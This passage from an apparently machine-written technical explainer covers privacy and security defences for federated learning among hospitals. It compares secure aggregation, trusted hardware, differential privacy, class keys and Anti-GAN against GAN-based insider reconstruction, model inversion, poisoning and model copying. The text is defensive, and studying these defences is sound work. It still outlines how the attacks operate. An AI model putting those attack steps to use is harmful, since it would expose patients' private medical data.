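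Multiparty computation is the wider family of methods in which several computers calculate something without any of them seeing the inputs. One common technique splits each number into random shares. B's 7 could become 52 and 55, which add to 107, or 7 when totals wrap around at 100. One server adds everybody's first shares, another adds the second shares, and only the two totals together give the answer. The hospitals have to trust that the two servers will not collude.

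The overhead is manageable for addition. Ten hospitals need 45 pairs of keys, and masking a parameter takes nine additions or subtractions. More complex operations have much higher overhead. In *Zen and the art of model adaptation*, Usynin, Rueckert and colleagues (2022) described the overhead of homomorphic encryption and multiparty computation as substantial, and judged that fully encrypted training was not yet possible in an acceptable time.

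Google, by contrast, has been moving from a system that combined secure aggregation with differential privacy to one that relies on trusted execution environments. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), who describe the new system in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, cite the difficulty of coordinating large numbers of phones that come and go and have limited computing power. The hospitals are easier to coordinate. Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues (2025), in *The Federation Strikes Back*, put the usual number of institutional participants at 5 to 10, with stable connections and ample computing power.

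### The server is blocked and the insider is not

The server's attack depends on reading one hospital's update. With secure aggregation, the server sees only the total, 12, and cannot tell which hospital contributed the 7. It could still try to reconstruct images from the total, but it would not know whose they were.

Masking still has two weaknesses. If the server colludes with C, it can remove C's masks and update and learn that A and B together contributed 11. With ten hospitals, it would need nine accomplices to isolate the tenth. The server can do this without accomplices by sending different hospitals different models. It can give nine of them parameters for which the network's output never changes, so that their updates are all zeros and the sum is the tenth hospital's update. The hospitals can prevent this second attack by comparing fingerprints of the models they receive before they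 train, which takes little effort.

The masks don't affect the employee's attack. They cancel before the server builds the global model, so every hospital receives the same parameters as it would without them. Hitaj and colleagues raised this objection to Google's protocol in 2017, noting that its security model treated only Google as a possible adversary and overlooked users who attack one another.

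Secure aggregation can even help the employee, because the server can no longer spot an update that an insider has enlarged to survive averaging.

### Keeping the model from the participants

The insider attack fails if participants never get a usable copy of the model. One way to arrange this is to put a trusted execution environment on each participant's computer. Daly and colleagues mention Intel's OpenFL, which protects the model in this way and lets the server check which code produced an update. The employee could not copy the parameters or replace the training program, but could still feed it mislabelled scans, because the hardware verifies only the code, not the data. The protected machine would also be in the attacker's own building, where a $159 interposer is a realistic threat.

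Google's new system moves training off participants' devices. Before uploading anything, a phone checks a public log of the programs allowed to process its data, then encrypts its training examples with a key tied to that list. A key service inside a trusted execution environment releases the decryption key only to machines running a listed program. Those machines do the training, and the listed programs are supposed to release only results protected by differential privacy. An insider would not receive the successive global models needed to train a generator. The hospitals, however, would have to send encrypted scans off-site, which they had ruled out, and a successful attack on the hardware would expose the scans themselves instead of updates computed from them.

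Other designs withhold part of the model. In split learning, which Usynin and colleagues used in some of their tests, participants run the first layers of the network and send the results to a server that runs the rest. Google's scheme for participants who each have only one class, described earlier, never sends anyone the parameters for another participant's class. Hitaj and colleagues also cite a system in which participants hand the whole computation to two servers that must not collude. They were not convinced that cryptography would solve the problem, and reported that the cryptographic solutions they explored were still vulnerable to some forms of their attack.

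All these arrangements work only while the model stays hidden. If the hospitals receive the finished classifier, anyone with a copy can attempt model inversion.

### Differential privacy and its unit

Hardware and cryptography control who can see a computation. Differential privacy limits what its result can reveal, whoever sees it. The training procedure adds random noise, so that the same data can lead to many different models, and the definition compares how likely those models are with and without a particular contribution. As Bell-Clark and colleagues state it, a procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one individual's contributions, and any set of outcomes $S$,

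$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

The inequality must also hold with $D$ and $D'$ exchanged. The number $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, such as one in 100,000. The privacy budget $\varepsilon$ sets how far the probabilities may differ. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an outcome that has a 1 per cent chance without your data has at most a 1.1 per cent chance with it, leaving $\delta$ aside. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the limit is 2.7 per cent. With $\varepsilon = 10$, the factor is about 22,000, so the limit is above 100 per cent and no longer restricts the probability.

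The protection differential privacy gives depends on what counts as one contribution. Usynin and colleagues give three possibilities: a record, a patient or an institution. With record-level protection, the two datasets differ by one scan, while with participant-level protection they differ by all of one hospital's data. A record-level guarantee extends to groups of records, but $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to the size of the group. If each scan is protected with $\varepsilon = 1$, a class of 40 scans is protected only with $\varepsilon = 40$, which is no protection in practice. The model can therefore learn what a rare disease looks like from 40 scans while the guarantee for each scan still holds, and the insider's generator only needs the model to have learned this.

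### Record-level noise against the insider attack

Hitaj and colleagues tested record-level noise using code from the researchers who had proposed it for this kind of training. In that scheme, each participant shares a limited number of gradient entries in each pass and divides its privacy budget equally among them. It uses eight ninths of each entry's portion to choose the entry privately and one ninth to add noise to its value. The victim and the attacker held the same halves of the data as in the two-participant tests without noise.

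With a privacy budget of 100 or 10 per parameter, training took longer but succeeded, and the generator produced good images. The attack also recovered the targeted face in the 41-participant test with differential privacy. With a budget of 0.01 per parameter, the generator failed, but the model also never learned to recognise anything.

The experiment behind this often-cited finding is less informative than it sounds. The budget is per parameter, so a participant sharing 10,000 entries at 10 each would use a total of 100,000 in a single pass, if the per-parameter budgets simply add up. Hitaj and colleagues themselves remark that budgets in the original scheme are very large and that their effect may be questionable. The results therefore cover one setting with next to no formal privacy and another with no learning, but not the case in between, where a better algorithm achieves a single-digit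 budget and the model still works.

For that middle ground, the researchers rely on the argument that the generator will succeed whenever the model can recognise the class, whatever noise was added during training. This is convincing for large classes. MNIST has about 6,000 examples of each digit, so hiding any one of them does not stop a model from learning what a 3 looks like. The argument is less certain for the faces, because each person has only ten photographs and a strict record-level budget would also limit what the model could learn from all ten together.

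"Deep Models Under the GAN" states that its attack doesn't break the guarantee of differential privacy. Differential privacy hides whether a particular photograph was in the training set, and it still does so when the attacker generates a different picture that looks like the same person. The paper compares this to using an encryption scheme against a more active eavesdropper than the scheme was designed for.

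### Protecting a whole participant

Hitaj and colleagues accept that protection at the level of the user or device would stop their attack, which follows from the definition. Suppose training without the one hospital that has treated the rare disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a model that can recognise it. With participant-level protection and $\varepsilon = 1$, including that hospital can raise the chance to at most 2.7 in 1,000, plus $\delta$. The insider would almost certainly have no such model to train a generator against. This remains true if the insider uploads false labels, since the guarantee holds whatever the other participants send.

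The drawback, by the same calculation, is that a model that cannot reveal the disease to the employee cannot diagnose it for a clinic either. Adding hospitals that have never seen a case does not change this. Participant-level protection therefore suits classes that many participants share.

In 2017, Hitaj and colleagues also doubted whether anyone could build a real system of this sort. Google has since built one for phones. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) calls the user a natural unit of privacy there, because each person's data is already on their own device. When Google trains models for its Gboard keyboard, it limits how often a device contributes and counts the rounds between its contributions when calculating the privacy budget. Daly and colleagues report that moving to trusted execution environments gave more accurate models with smaller budgets, because the server can now schedule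 each device's contributions in advance.

### Why ten participants are too few

The usual method starts by clipping. If the length of a participant's update, treated as a vector, exceeds a limit $C$, the clipping norm, the procedure scales it down to $C$. It then adds up the $n$ updates, adds noise with standard deviation $zC$ to every coordinate of the sum, where $z$ is the noise multiplier, and divides by $n$. The noise in the average therefore has standard deviation

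$$\frac{zC}{n}$$

per coordinate. With $C = 1$ and $z = 1$, this is 0.1 for ten participants and 0.0001 for ten thousand.

Those numbers can be applied to a model with a million parameters. An average update of length 1, spread evenly, changes each parameter by 0.001. With ten thousand participants, the noise in each parameter is a tenth of that change and training can proceed, but with ten participants the noise is a hundred times the change.

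The ten hospitals would not even get a good guarantee in return, because every round uses up some of the budget. By a standard method of accounting, $T$ rounds in which everyone takes part cost $\rho = T/2z^2$, which converts to

$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)} .$$

For 20 rounds with $z = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, $\rho$ is 10 and $\varepsilon$ is about 31. This calculation treats a hospital as absent if its update is all zeros. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, the insider attack also took 20 rounds with ten participants. An $\varepsilon$ of 31 guarantees almost no privacy, because the definition allows for an attacker who already knows what pattern to look for. Along that pattern, a hospital can contribute up to 0.1 to the average, and the noise is no larger. In practice, the insider attack would probably fail anyway, because this much noise would leave the model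 barely able to learn.

It also matters who adds the noise. If each of the ten hospitals adds the full amount to its own update because it trusts nobody else to do it, the average carries noise of 0.32 instead of 0.1. With ten thousand participants, the average carries 100 times as much noise as it would if the full amount were added only once. Secure aggregation avoids this because each participant can add a small share of the noise and the server sees only the total. A trusted execution environment can also avoid it by adding the noise once, inside the protected machine.

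Protecting individual patients instead of whole hospitals is a more promising option. Each hospital would clip every patient's contribution separately, and the average would cover thousands of people. With ten thousand patients in each step, the noise falls back to 0.0001. A class of one patient's scans would then be as hard to learn as the rare disease was under participant-level protection. A class of 40 patients would remain learnable, but a typical scan of the disease reveals little.

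### Differential privacy and the finished model

The unit of privacy also matters for model inversion. A classifier trained with record-level noise can still recognise each person it was trained on, so an attacker can still search for a face that it labels "Alice". In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found that standard differential privacy did little to stop their GAN-assisted attack.

The evidence that these protections work looks stronger for attacks that use gradients during training. Usynin and colleagues tested reconstruction attacks on medical and other images, and found that a single measure such as differential privacy can be enough to stop an attack that works backwards from a participant's gradients. They caution that attackers can adapt, and that differential privacy typically reduces accuracy a great deal. Their result concerns the recovery of the particular images behind one update,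 which is much closer to what record-level noise is meant to prevent. It does not apply to an attacker who has the finished model and a generator trained on public faces.

### Poisoning, evasion and copying

The general protections do less against the remaining attacks, which mostly use access the attacker is supposed to have. In their survey, Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues similarly class cryptography, differential privacy and secure aggregation as privacy measures, separate from measures against malicious participants.

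Secure aggregation lets a poisoned update through and hides it from inspection, and Usynin and colleagues warn that cryptographic protection of inputs makes it easier to insert a backdoor. Clipping for participant-level privacy helps a little. It scales an update boosted by a factor of 6.7 back down to the clipping norm, so with ten participants and $C = 1$ a single hospital can move the average by at most 0.1 in any round. A poisoner can still make progress within that limit over many rounds.

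A customer who doctors a scan for an insurance claim and one who copies the model from its answers are both using the service as intended. A trusted execution environment would keep the parameters from being stolen, but it wouldn't hide the confidence scores, because the hospitals sell them. Hitaj and colleagues mention CryptoNets, a Microsoft system that classifies encrypted inputs and returns encrypted answers. It would protect the patients of an honest clinic, but it would also stop the hospitals from looking for suspicious queries.

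The table assumes ordinary federated learning, in which every participant receives the global model.

| Attack | Trusted execution environment on the server | Secure aggregation | Record-level differential privacy | Participant-level differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reconstruction by the server** | Stops it, unless the operator can break the hardware | Stops attacks on single updates, if the participants check that they all received the same model | Protects single records if participants add the noise before uploading | Stops it if participants add the noise before uploading, at a high cost in accuracy |
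| **Reconstruction by an insider** | No effect | No effect | Little effect on classes with many records | Stops it in principle; with ten participants, the noise ruins the model |
| **Model inversion** | Prevents theft from the server, but participants have copies | No effect | Little effect | Protects classes held by one participant, which the model then cannot learn |
| **Poisoning** | Checks the server's code, not the participants' data | No effect on the poison, and hides it from inspection | Limits the influence of one record | Limits the influence of one participant per round |
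| **Evasion** | No effect | No effect | Not designed for it | Not designed for it |
| **Model copying** | Hides the parameters but not the answers | No effect | Not designed for it | Not designed for it |

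## Deciding whether an attack-specific defence is needed

Good general protections still leave the hospitals exposed to a dishonest employee, a poisoner and some of their own customers. Researchers developed attack-specific defences because of gaps like these. In *Key Protected Classification for Collaborative Learning* (2019), Sariyildiz, Cinbis and Ayday proposed class keys, which hide the scores that the attacker's generator needs. The only other remedy they knew of for the 2017 GAN attack was differential privacy. In *Secure collaborative deep learning against GAN attacks in the internet of things* (2021), Chen, Fu and colleagues designed a training protocol that keeps the model's parameters from the participants. They believed it was the first protocol aimed at GAN attacks on collaborative learning, although class keys are older. *DeGain* (2025) describes a way to identify participants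 who manipulate the models they upload in order to reconstruct other people's data.

### How surveys sort the defences

Zhang, Yu, Tian and Yu organise their survey, *Generative Adversarial Networks*, around the attacks. They cover the threats GANs pose to machine-learning systems, why GANs suit certain attacks, the strategies attackers can use, and the countermeasures that can work. They knew of no earlier survey that had systematically categorised these attacks.

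Cai and colleagues, in the 2021 survey also called *Generative Adversarial Networks*, instead sort by what needs protecting: the privacy of data, the privacy of models, or security. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues sort by aim, with separate taxonomies for security and privacy, and criticise most earlier surveys for treating one or the other in isolation.

The insider attack falls on both sides of that division. The employee corrupts the training with false labels, which is a security problem, in order to see another hospital's patients, which is a privacy problem. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) explains why existing defences may miss participants who combine the two. Defences built for an untrusted server do little against poisoned updates, while robust aggregation, which limits the effect of unusual updates on the average, protects the model's accuracy but not the participants'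 data.

Raj and colleagues sort defences mainly by where they act: on the training data, the participants' updates, the global model or the server. They decided against sorting by attack because many mechanisms handle several attacks. As a result, the same tool appears under several headings, such as homomorphic encryption, which is both a way to hide updates and a way to catch poisoned ones. This arrangement helps an engineer see where a measure fits into the system, but it is less useful to a hospital that already has secure aggregation and is deciding whether to pay for another defence, because neither of the newer surveys separates general protections from attack-specific defences.

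### What separates the two kinds

A trusted execution environment protects the place where data are processed, secure aggregation protects the messages that participants send, and differential privacy limits the statistical trace that someone's data leave in the result. An attack-specific defence blocks a step that the attack depends on. Class keys, for example, hide the target class's score from the attacker, whose generator can't improve without it.

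The choice of defence also affects whom the hospitals have to trust. With secure hardware or secure aggregation, they rely on a chip maker or on one another instead of the server's operator. Attack-specific defences often require them to trust the operator again. To identify a cheating participant, as in *DeGain*, the server presumably has to examine each upload, and an operator who can examine uploads can also try to reconstruct scans from them.

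The assurance that a defence works may be a proof or an experiment. The inequality that defines differential privacy holds against every attacker, including those who use methods nobody has invented yet. Class keys are supported by a plausible argument and by experiments on handwritten digits and a small collection of faces. Raj and colleagues warn that a defence can behave very differently in experiments when researchers change how they divide the data among simulated participants, and that most studies try only one uneven division. This criterion does not cleanly separate attack-specific defences from general protections, because a trusted execution environment is a general protection whose security rests on a manufacturer's engineering rather than a proof.

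The defences also disadvantage different people. The accuracy lost to differential privacy hurts patients with rare diseases most. Detection can penalise an honest participant, because many checks flag updates that differ from a reference pattern. The one hospital that treats the rare disease sends updates unlike anyone else's, which makes it the insider's target and also the participant most likely to be flagged by mistake.

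The most useful criterion is whether the protection still holds when the attack changes. One way to check is to write the assurance as a single sentence and see whether it refers to the attacker's method. "The operator sees only the total of the ten updates" refers to no method, so it remains true if the operator replaces the GAN with something newer. "The attacker cannot compute the score that the generator needs" depends on the attacker using that score, so it gives no protection against an attack that does not.

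### Defences that cross the line

Some defences have features of both kinds. *An Accuracy-Lossless Perturbation Method for Defending Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2020) describes a method in which participants work with perturbed parameters and the server later removes the noise to recover the true gradients, so training loses no accuracy. The method targets curious participants who try to reconstruct data or find out whether a particular record was in the training set. It should also hamper a GAN attack, since the attacker's discriminator would be a copy of the perturbed model. It belongs with the general protections because it protects the model itself, which many attacks need. However, the server has to keep the noise secret, and an employee who uploads false labels goes beyond the curious behaviour the method targets.

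Chen and colleagues mention GAN attacks in their title, but their protocol is general by the same criterion. Participants train the model by interacting with the system and never hold the parameters, so any attack that needs the parameters fails. However, the protocol uses separate algorithms for the different layers of a convolutional network, a common design for image classifiers, so other designs might need new ones.

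Class keys are an attack-specific defence, although they resemble cryptography. Each participant creates a secret random vector for each of its classes, and Sariyildiz and colleagues compare the vector's length to that of a password. But the keys hide only the class score, so their assurance doesn't extend to attacks that work without it. If the participants want a complete classifier, they also have to publish the keys once training ends, so the keys offer no protection against later model inversion.

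A system that combines general and attack-specific protections may need to be judged part by part. Raj and colleagues describe a scheme in which the server compares encrypted updates and discards the suspicious ones, even when up to half of the participants are malicious. The encryption is a general protection, while the comparison is a defence against poisoning.

### Fuzzy extractors and model inversion

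A fuzzy extractor turns a noisy measurement, such as a fingerprint or a photograph of a face, into a secret that a slightly different measurement can reproduce. Cryptographers developed fuzzy extractors more than two decades ago for noisy secrets such as biometrics. In *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors*, Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena (2025) studied them as a defence for face log-in systems.

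Face recognition systems convert each photograph into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that is similar for different photographs of the same person. If the operator stores embeddings unprotected, a thief can train a network to turn them back into faces, and earlier attacks of this sort succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. Encryption does not help if the thief takes everything, because the system must also store the key. An ordinary password hash does not work either, because two photographs of the same person never give exactly the same numbers.

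A fuzzy extractor handles the variation by storing a correction. Suppose an embedding is a single number, 23, and the system rounds to multiples of ten. At enrolment, it rounds 23 to 20 and stores the offset, −3, along with a hash of 23. At the next log-in, the camera gives 26. The system adds the offset to get 23, rounds to 20, and subtracts the offset to recover 23, so the hashes match. If a stranger's embedding is 31, the same steps give 28, 30 and then 33, so the hashes differ and the log-in fails.

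Real systems apply the same procedure to many numbers at once, with a regular grid of points in place of the multiples of ten. Prabhakar and colleagues prove a limit on what a thief can learn from the stored hash and correction. For an extractor that uses a suitable one-way hash,

$$P[\text{thief finds an embedding within } t \text{ of the original}] \le \varepsilon_{FE} + \varepsilon_{OW} + \alpha .$$

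Here $t$ is the distance within which two embeddings count as the same person. $\varepsilon_{FE}$ limits how well anyone can tell the extracted secret from random data, $\varepsilon_{OW}$ is the chance of reversing the hash, and $\alpha$ allows for close embeddings that fail to reproduce the secret. A thief who found a close embedding could usually reverse the hash by running the log-in procedure on that embedding to obtain an input that gives the stored hash. Reversing the hash is supposed to be infeasible.

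The bound covers any practical attack method, but it depends on assumptions about the embeddings. In the example, a thief can work out from the stored −3 that the number ends in 3, which leaves ten candidates out of a hundred. Prabhakar and colleagues found a similar leak in Facial-FE, an existing extractor for faces, by testing candidate people against a stored offset. Photographs of the right person usually led to the same grid point, while a wrong person's photographs often scattered across several, so the attacker could rule that person out. With one type of grid, this reduced the uncertainty about the secret from 3.62 bits to 0.024, raising the chance that the attacker's best guess was right from roughly 8 per cent to 98 per cent. The starting uncertainty is low because the test used only about 10,000 people, so the drop matters more than the starting figure.

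They then built a complete attack, PIPE, which succeeded over 60 per cent of the time against earlier extractors, including some on which previous attacks had succeeded as little as 0.8 per cent of the time. Given two enrolments of each image, they also recovered the exact embeddings of all 1,000 test images from another extractor, based on random grids. Their replacement, Snapper-FE, resisted every attack they tried, and they proved it secure if the embeddings are sufficiently unpredictable.

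Fuzzy extractors count as a general protection, even in a system that uses them only against model inversion, because their security guarantee depends on the data rather than the attacker's method. That guarantee fails if the data do not fit its assumptions, as happened with Facial-FE on real faces. But the alternatives were not obviously better. Prabhakar and colleagues cite attacks that identified at least 30 per cent of users despite defences built into the training of models that kept at least 80 per cent accuracy.

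The hospitals could use a fuzzy extractor to protect a staff face log-in, but not their classifier. An extractor can confirm that two measurements match, but it can't produce the diagnosis a clinic needs. The employee can also attack the classifier without stealing a database.

### A decision procedure

A defender can decide what to add in three steps.

1. **Find what is still open.** List the conditions the attack needs and cross out those that the general protections already break. Use the settings that the system will actually run with. "We use differential privacy" is not enough without the unit and the budget.
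2. **Price a stronger general protection.** Look for one that would break a remaining condition, and work out its cost in accuracy, computing, delay and staff time.
3. **Add an attack-specific defence for what remains.** Check that it does not need information that a general protection hides.

If no practical defence works, the defender can accept the risk or remove what the attacker wants, for example by dropping a disease from the list of labels.

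Whether a defence's drawbacks are acceptable depends on whom they affect. Suppose patient-level differential privacy lowered the classifier's detection rate for the rare disease from 85 to 70 per cent. The clinics would miss 15 more of every 100 patients with the disease. An attack-specific defence that only slowed training would then be easier to justify, despite its weaker assurance.

### The decision for the ten hospitals

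| Attack | What remains open | Stronger general protection | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reconstruction by the server operator** | Little, if the hospitals use secure aggregation and compare the models they receive | Not needed | No attack-specific defence |
| **Reconstruction by an employee** | The employee receives every global model | Patient-level differential privacy, at some cost in accuracy | Depends on the size of the class |
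| **Model inversion** | Every hospital keeps a copy of the classifier | Keep the only copy on a guarded server; hospitals then depend on that server | Add a defence if hospitals keep copies and small classes remain exposed |
| **Poisoning** | The server averages in corrupt updates | Clipping limits the damage per round | Add a defence |
| **Evasion** | Customers choose their own inputs | None that fits | Add a defence |
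| **Model copying** | Customers receive confidence scores | None that fits | Add a defence |

Whether the hospitals need a specific defence against the employee depends on what a trial attack reveals. If a class of 40 patients yields only generic scans, patient-level noise is enough and class keys would add little. If a class has only one patient, enough noise to protect that person would leave the model unable to recognise the disease, so the hospitals might as well leave the class out. Class keys are worth considering when a class has a handful of patients and the trial reveals something about them.

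A check for poisoned updates conflicts with secure aggregation. If the operator does not control the building, the hospitals could run the check and the averaging together inside a trusted execution environment. They could instead use encryption that allows comparisons, which is slower but does not require trusting the hardware.

### Arguments for stopping at general protections

The main argument for using general protections alone is that attackers can change their method. If class keys stop the generator, the employee might try subtracting their own gradient from the average, as Shrikanth and colleagues did to recover text without a GAN. Raj and colleagues prefer defences that handle several threats to those built for one attack, partly because the broader defences need less tuning for each attack.

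The GAN attack may also be too limited to justify its own defence. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues list three limitations of the insider version. The first two are that the attack requires changing the model's architecture and that the attacker's influence fades, but later work weakens both. The third is that the attack does not recover exact records. This still holds, and for large classes it is a good reason to spend the money elsewhere.

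### Arguments for adding attack-specific defences

The hospitals have no suitable general protection against evasion or copying, and general protections can only limit the damage from poisoning, so the disagreement is mostly about privacy. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) repeats Hitaj's claim that enough noise to stop the insider attack would leave the global model relatively useless. The claim is convincing for hospital-level noise but weaker for patient-level noise. Sariyildiz and colleagues present class keys as a way to avoid this trade-off.

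General protections can also worsen an attack they were not designed for, so a hospital cannot assume that adding another one is harmless. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* reports that existing defences fall short against participants who send malicious updates to reconstruct data, and in some cases increase the leakage.

The need for an attack-specific defence depends largely on how easily the attacker can replace the step it blocks. An insider's generator can hardly work without the target class's score, so class keys could seriously hinder this attack. But an employee who can switch to another method needs the score less. The hospitals should therefore adopt class keys only if the GAN attack reveals more about their patients than the other attacks the same employee could use.

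## Defending federated learning against GAN reconstruction

The employee's generator depends on four things that the hospitals could take away: training images that look like patients' scans, a score for the target class, a working copy of the global model, and a way to get false labels into that model. Researchers have designed at least one defence that targets each one. Another defence, *DeGain*, is meant to identify the attacker from the updates they upload.

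### Changing what the victim trains on

Zhang and Luo (2020), in *Exploiting Defenses against GAN-Based Feature Inference Attacks in Federated Learning*, proposed Anti-GAN, which a participant can adopt without anyone else's cooperation. The participant trains on blends of real and generated images. Everything it uploads comes from these blends, so even a perfect reconstruction would recover only a blend. It is difficult to make images that look wrong to a person but still train a classifier correctly.

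The victim starts by training its own GAN on its private images. Both networks also receive the class label, so the generator can produce, say, a 3 on request. Zhang and Luo then add a penalty to the generator's loss. They divide each generated image into small windows, 5 by 5 pixels in their tests, and measure how much the pixel values vary within each window:

$$L_{\text{obf}} = \sum_i \left(\mathrm{Var}(w_i) - v_e\right)^2$$

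Here $w_i$ is a window and $v_e$ is a target variance that the victim chooses. Suppose pixels run from −1 for black to 1 for white, and $v_e$ is 0.4. A blank patch of background has a variance of 0 and adds 0.16 to the loss, which the generator can reduce only by putting noise there. A window with 5 white pixels and 20 black ones has a variance of 0.64 and adds only about 0.06, so changing it can lower the loss by less. A target of 0.8 spreads noise over the whole image, although the overall pattern remains.

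The discriminator also changes. It no longer receives the images themselves, only the output of the first layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier already trained on a large public photograph collection. Early layers of this kind respond to simple features that are useful in many classification tasks. The generator therefore has to match the real images' features but not their appearance. With $C$ for the borrowed layer and $y$ for the class label, the full objective is

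$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}[\log D(C(x)\,|\,y)] + \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(C(G(z|y))))] + \lambda L_{\text{obf}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the noise penalty.

A federated model trained on these generated images alone lost about 20 per cent of its accuracy. The last step recovers most of that by blending each generated image $x'$ with a real image $x$ of the same class:

$$\hat{x} = \mu x + (1-\mu)x'$$

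Four pixels are enough to show the effect of the mixing weight $\mu$.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Generated 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Blend with $\mu = 0.5$ | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| Blend with $\mu = 0.8$ | −0.68 | 0.84 | 0.64 | −0.88 |

With equal weights, the third pixel turns from white to mid-grey. With $\mu = 0.8$, the blend is close to the real image.

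The victim uses each real image in only one blend, because known attacks on an earlier blending scheme, InstaHide, compare several blends that contain the same image. Zhang and Luo say that the generated image therefore acts as a one-time mask. This mask is much weaker than those in secure aggregation, which make every value equally likely. If $\mu$ is 0.5 and a blended pixel is 0.6, the real pixel must lie between 0.2 and 1, whatever the generated pixel was. The victim keeps $\mu$ secret, but an attacker could try a range of values.

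### How well Anti-GAN worked

Zhang and Luo removed the components one at a time and trained on MNIST to see what each contributes. They measured accuracy loss relative to a model trained on the real images, so a 5 per cent loss would take a model from 99 per cent to about 94.

| Version | Relative accuracy loss | Protection, judged by eye |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 5% | Best balance with accuracy |
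| Without the noise penalty | 4.1% | Hardly any |
| Without the borrowed layer | 11% | Protects the images |
| Without mixing | 22.4% | The attacker learned nothing |

The version that protected best was the least accurate. Mixing real images back into the training set restores accuracy but also gives the attacker real data to reconstruct. As $\mu$ rose, the attacker's reconstructed digits became clearer.

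In these tests, Zhang and Luo trained the attacker's GAN directly on the defender's data instead of running the attack through federated rounds, because they found that the original attack needed careful tuning and timing. This should exaggerate what an insider could recover, since an insider sees only how those data change the global model. Even so, some MNIST digits stayed recognisable at the various noise settings they tried.

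The attacker recovered little from the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. This is weak evidence for the defence, because Huang and colleagues had poor results on these photographs with no defence in place. So did Zhu, Huang and Xie (2024) in *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy*, although they had not tuned the attack for these images.

Anti-GAN requires little trust because the victim does the blending itself, but each victim has to train a GAN and accept a less accurate model. Huang and colleagues consider both drawbacks serious, though they did not run the method. An attacker could still get a rough outline, and an attacker who knows about the defence might train a network to remove the noise.

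### Hiding the class score

Class keys leave the victim's images unchanged. In an ordinary classifier, the last layer holds a list of weights for each class, and every participant receives all of these lists with the global model. Sariyildiz and colleagues replace each list with a random key that its owner keeps secret. The shared network $\phi$ turns an image into an embedding scaled to length 1, and the score for class $c$ is

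$$g(x,c) = \langle \phi(x), \psi_c \rangle,$$

where $\psi_c$ is the key and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose the key for the rare disease is (0.6, 0.8) and a real scan has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). The scan scores 0.96. If the employee guesses the key (0.6, −0.8), the same scan scores 0. A generator trained to raise the guessed score has no reason to produce anything like it.

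Secret keys complicate training. The usual loss compares the score for the correct class with the scores for all the others, and no participant can now compute those. Sariyildiz and colleagues instead compare it with an average over all the keys that anyone might have drawn from a standard normal distribution:

$$p(c|x) = \frac{\exp\langle \phi(x), \psi_c\rangle}{\mathbb{E}_\psi[\exp\langle \phi(x), \psi\rangle]}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_\psi[\exp\langle \phi(x), \psi\rangle] = \exp\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2\right)$$

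Every embedding has length 1, so the average is the same for every image and has no effect on training. Each participant trains the network to turn its images' embeddings towards its own keys.

Two random directions in a space of many dimensions are almost perpendicular. For keys of norm 1 with $d$ entries, the typical overlap is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.09 for 128 entries and 0.008 for 16,384. Keys with many entries would normally require a large final layer with many more weights to train. Sariyildiz and colleagues avoid this with a layer of fixed random weights, shared by all participants, that expands a short embedding to the same number of entries as the key. Training usually took longer with this layer.

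### Attacks on the keys

In the first test, the attacker had the exact key, and the attack succeeded much as it does against an ordinary classifier. In the second, the attacker had a key at a set distance from the real one. Generated digits became unrecognisable at a distance of 0.5 and faces at 1.1. Two random keys of length 1 are usually about 1.4 apart.

In the third test, five participants, all of them attackers, shared the MNIST digits and used random keys of about 16,000 entries. A separate digit classifier scored 0 per cent on the images their generators produced. On the AT&T faces, however, attackers with short random keys tended to produce images that probably belonged to another participant's class, and the reconstructions got worse only as the keys grew longer. Even a random key with 128 entries should be well beyond the 1.1 distance mark, so distance cannot fully explain the protection.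 A generator aimed at a random key may settle on the nearest real class.

Training with keys has little effect on accuracy. On the face data, every participant reached at least 95 per cent in tests with two, three or five participants. With all the data in one place, a network trained with keys scored 94.8 per cent on CIFAR-10, against 94.0 with the usual loss, and 73.6 against 74.2 on CIFAR-100. But the collaborative tests stopped at five participants, who trained in turn, and Sariyildiz and colleagues report that training became difficult at that number. The tests therefore don't cover a case such as ten hospitals that average their updates.

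Sariyildiz and colleagues also argue that an attacker has no signal for guessing a key better than at random. This claim needs more testing, because the victim's updates depend on the key. The gradient of the training loss with respect to the embedding is $-\psi_c$, the key with its sign reversed, and the employee can see the combined effect of everyone's updates in each new global model. In the three tests, the attacker either received information about the key or guessed at random, and never tried to work it out from the updates.

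Each owner makes and holds its own class keys, so it does not have to trust the server or the other participants to keep a secret. The keys may not stop an insider who works without a generator. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* describes an insider who uploads manipulated gradients and then uses gradient inversion, which adjusts made-up images until they would have produced the observed gradients. The standard form solves for unknown labels along with the images, and an attacker might be able to treat an unknown key the same way. Some standard defences for robustness or privacy helped the insider in the paper, improving the reconstructed images by 10 to 15 per cent over the baseline.

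### Keeping the model from the participants

An insider who never holds the shared model's parameters can't use the model as a GAN's discriminator. The 2021 protocol by Chen and colleagues relies on this, and is also meant to keep the participants' data from the server. Such a protocol has to disguise every kind of calculation in the network, and some are easier to disguise than others.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MP-CLF*, use matrix blinding, which disguises selected parameters and the participants' data. The simplest form of the idea starts with a layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a table of weights $W$. Someone picks a secret invertible matrix $R$ and hands out disguised versions of both, which give the right answer when multiplied:

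$$(WR^{-1})(Rx) = Wx$$

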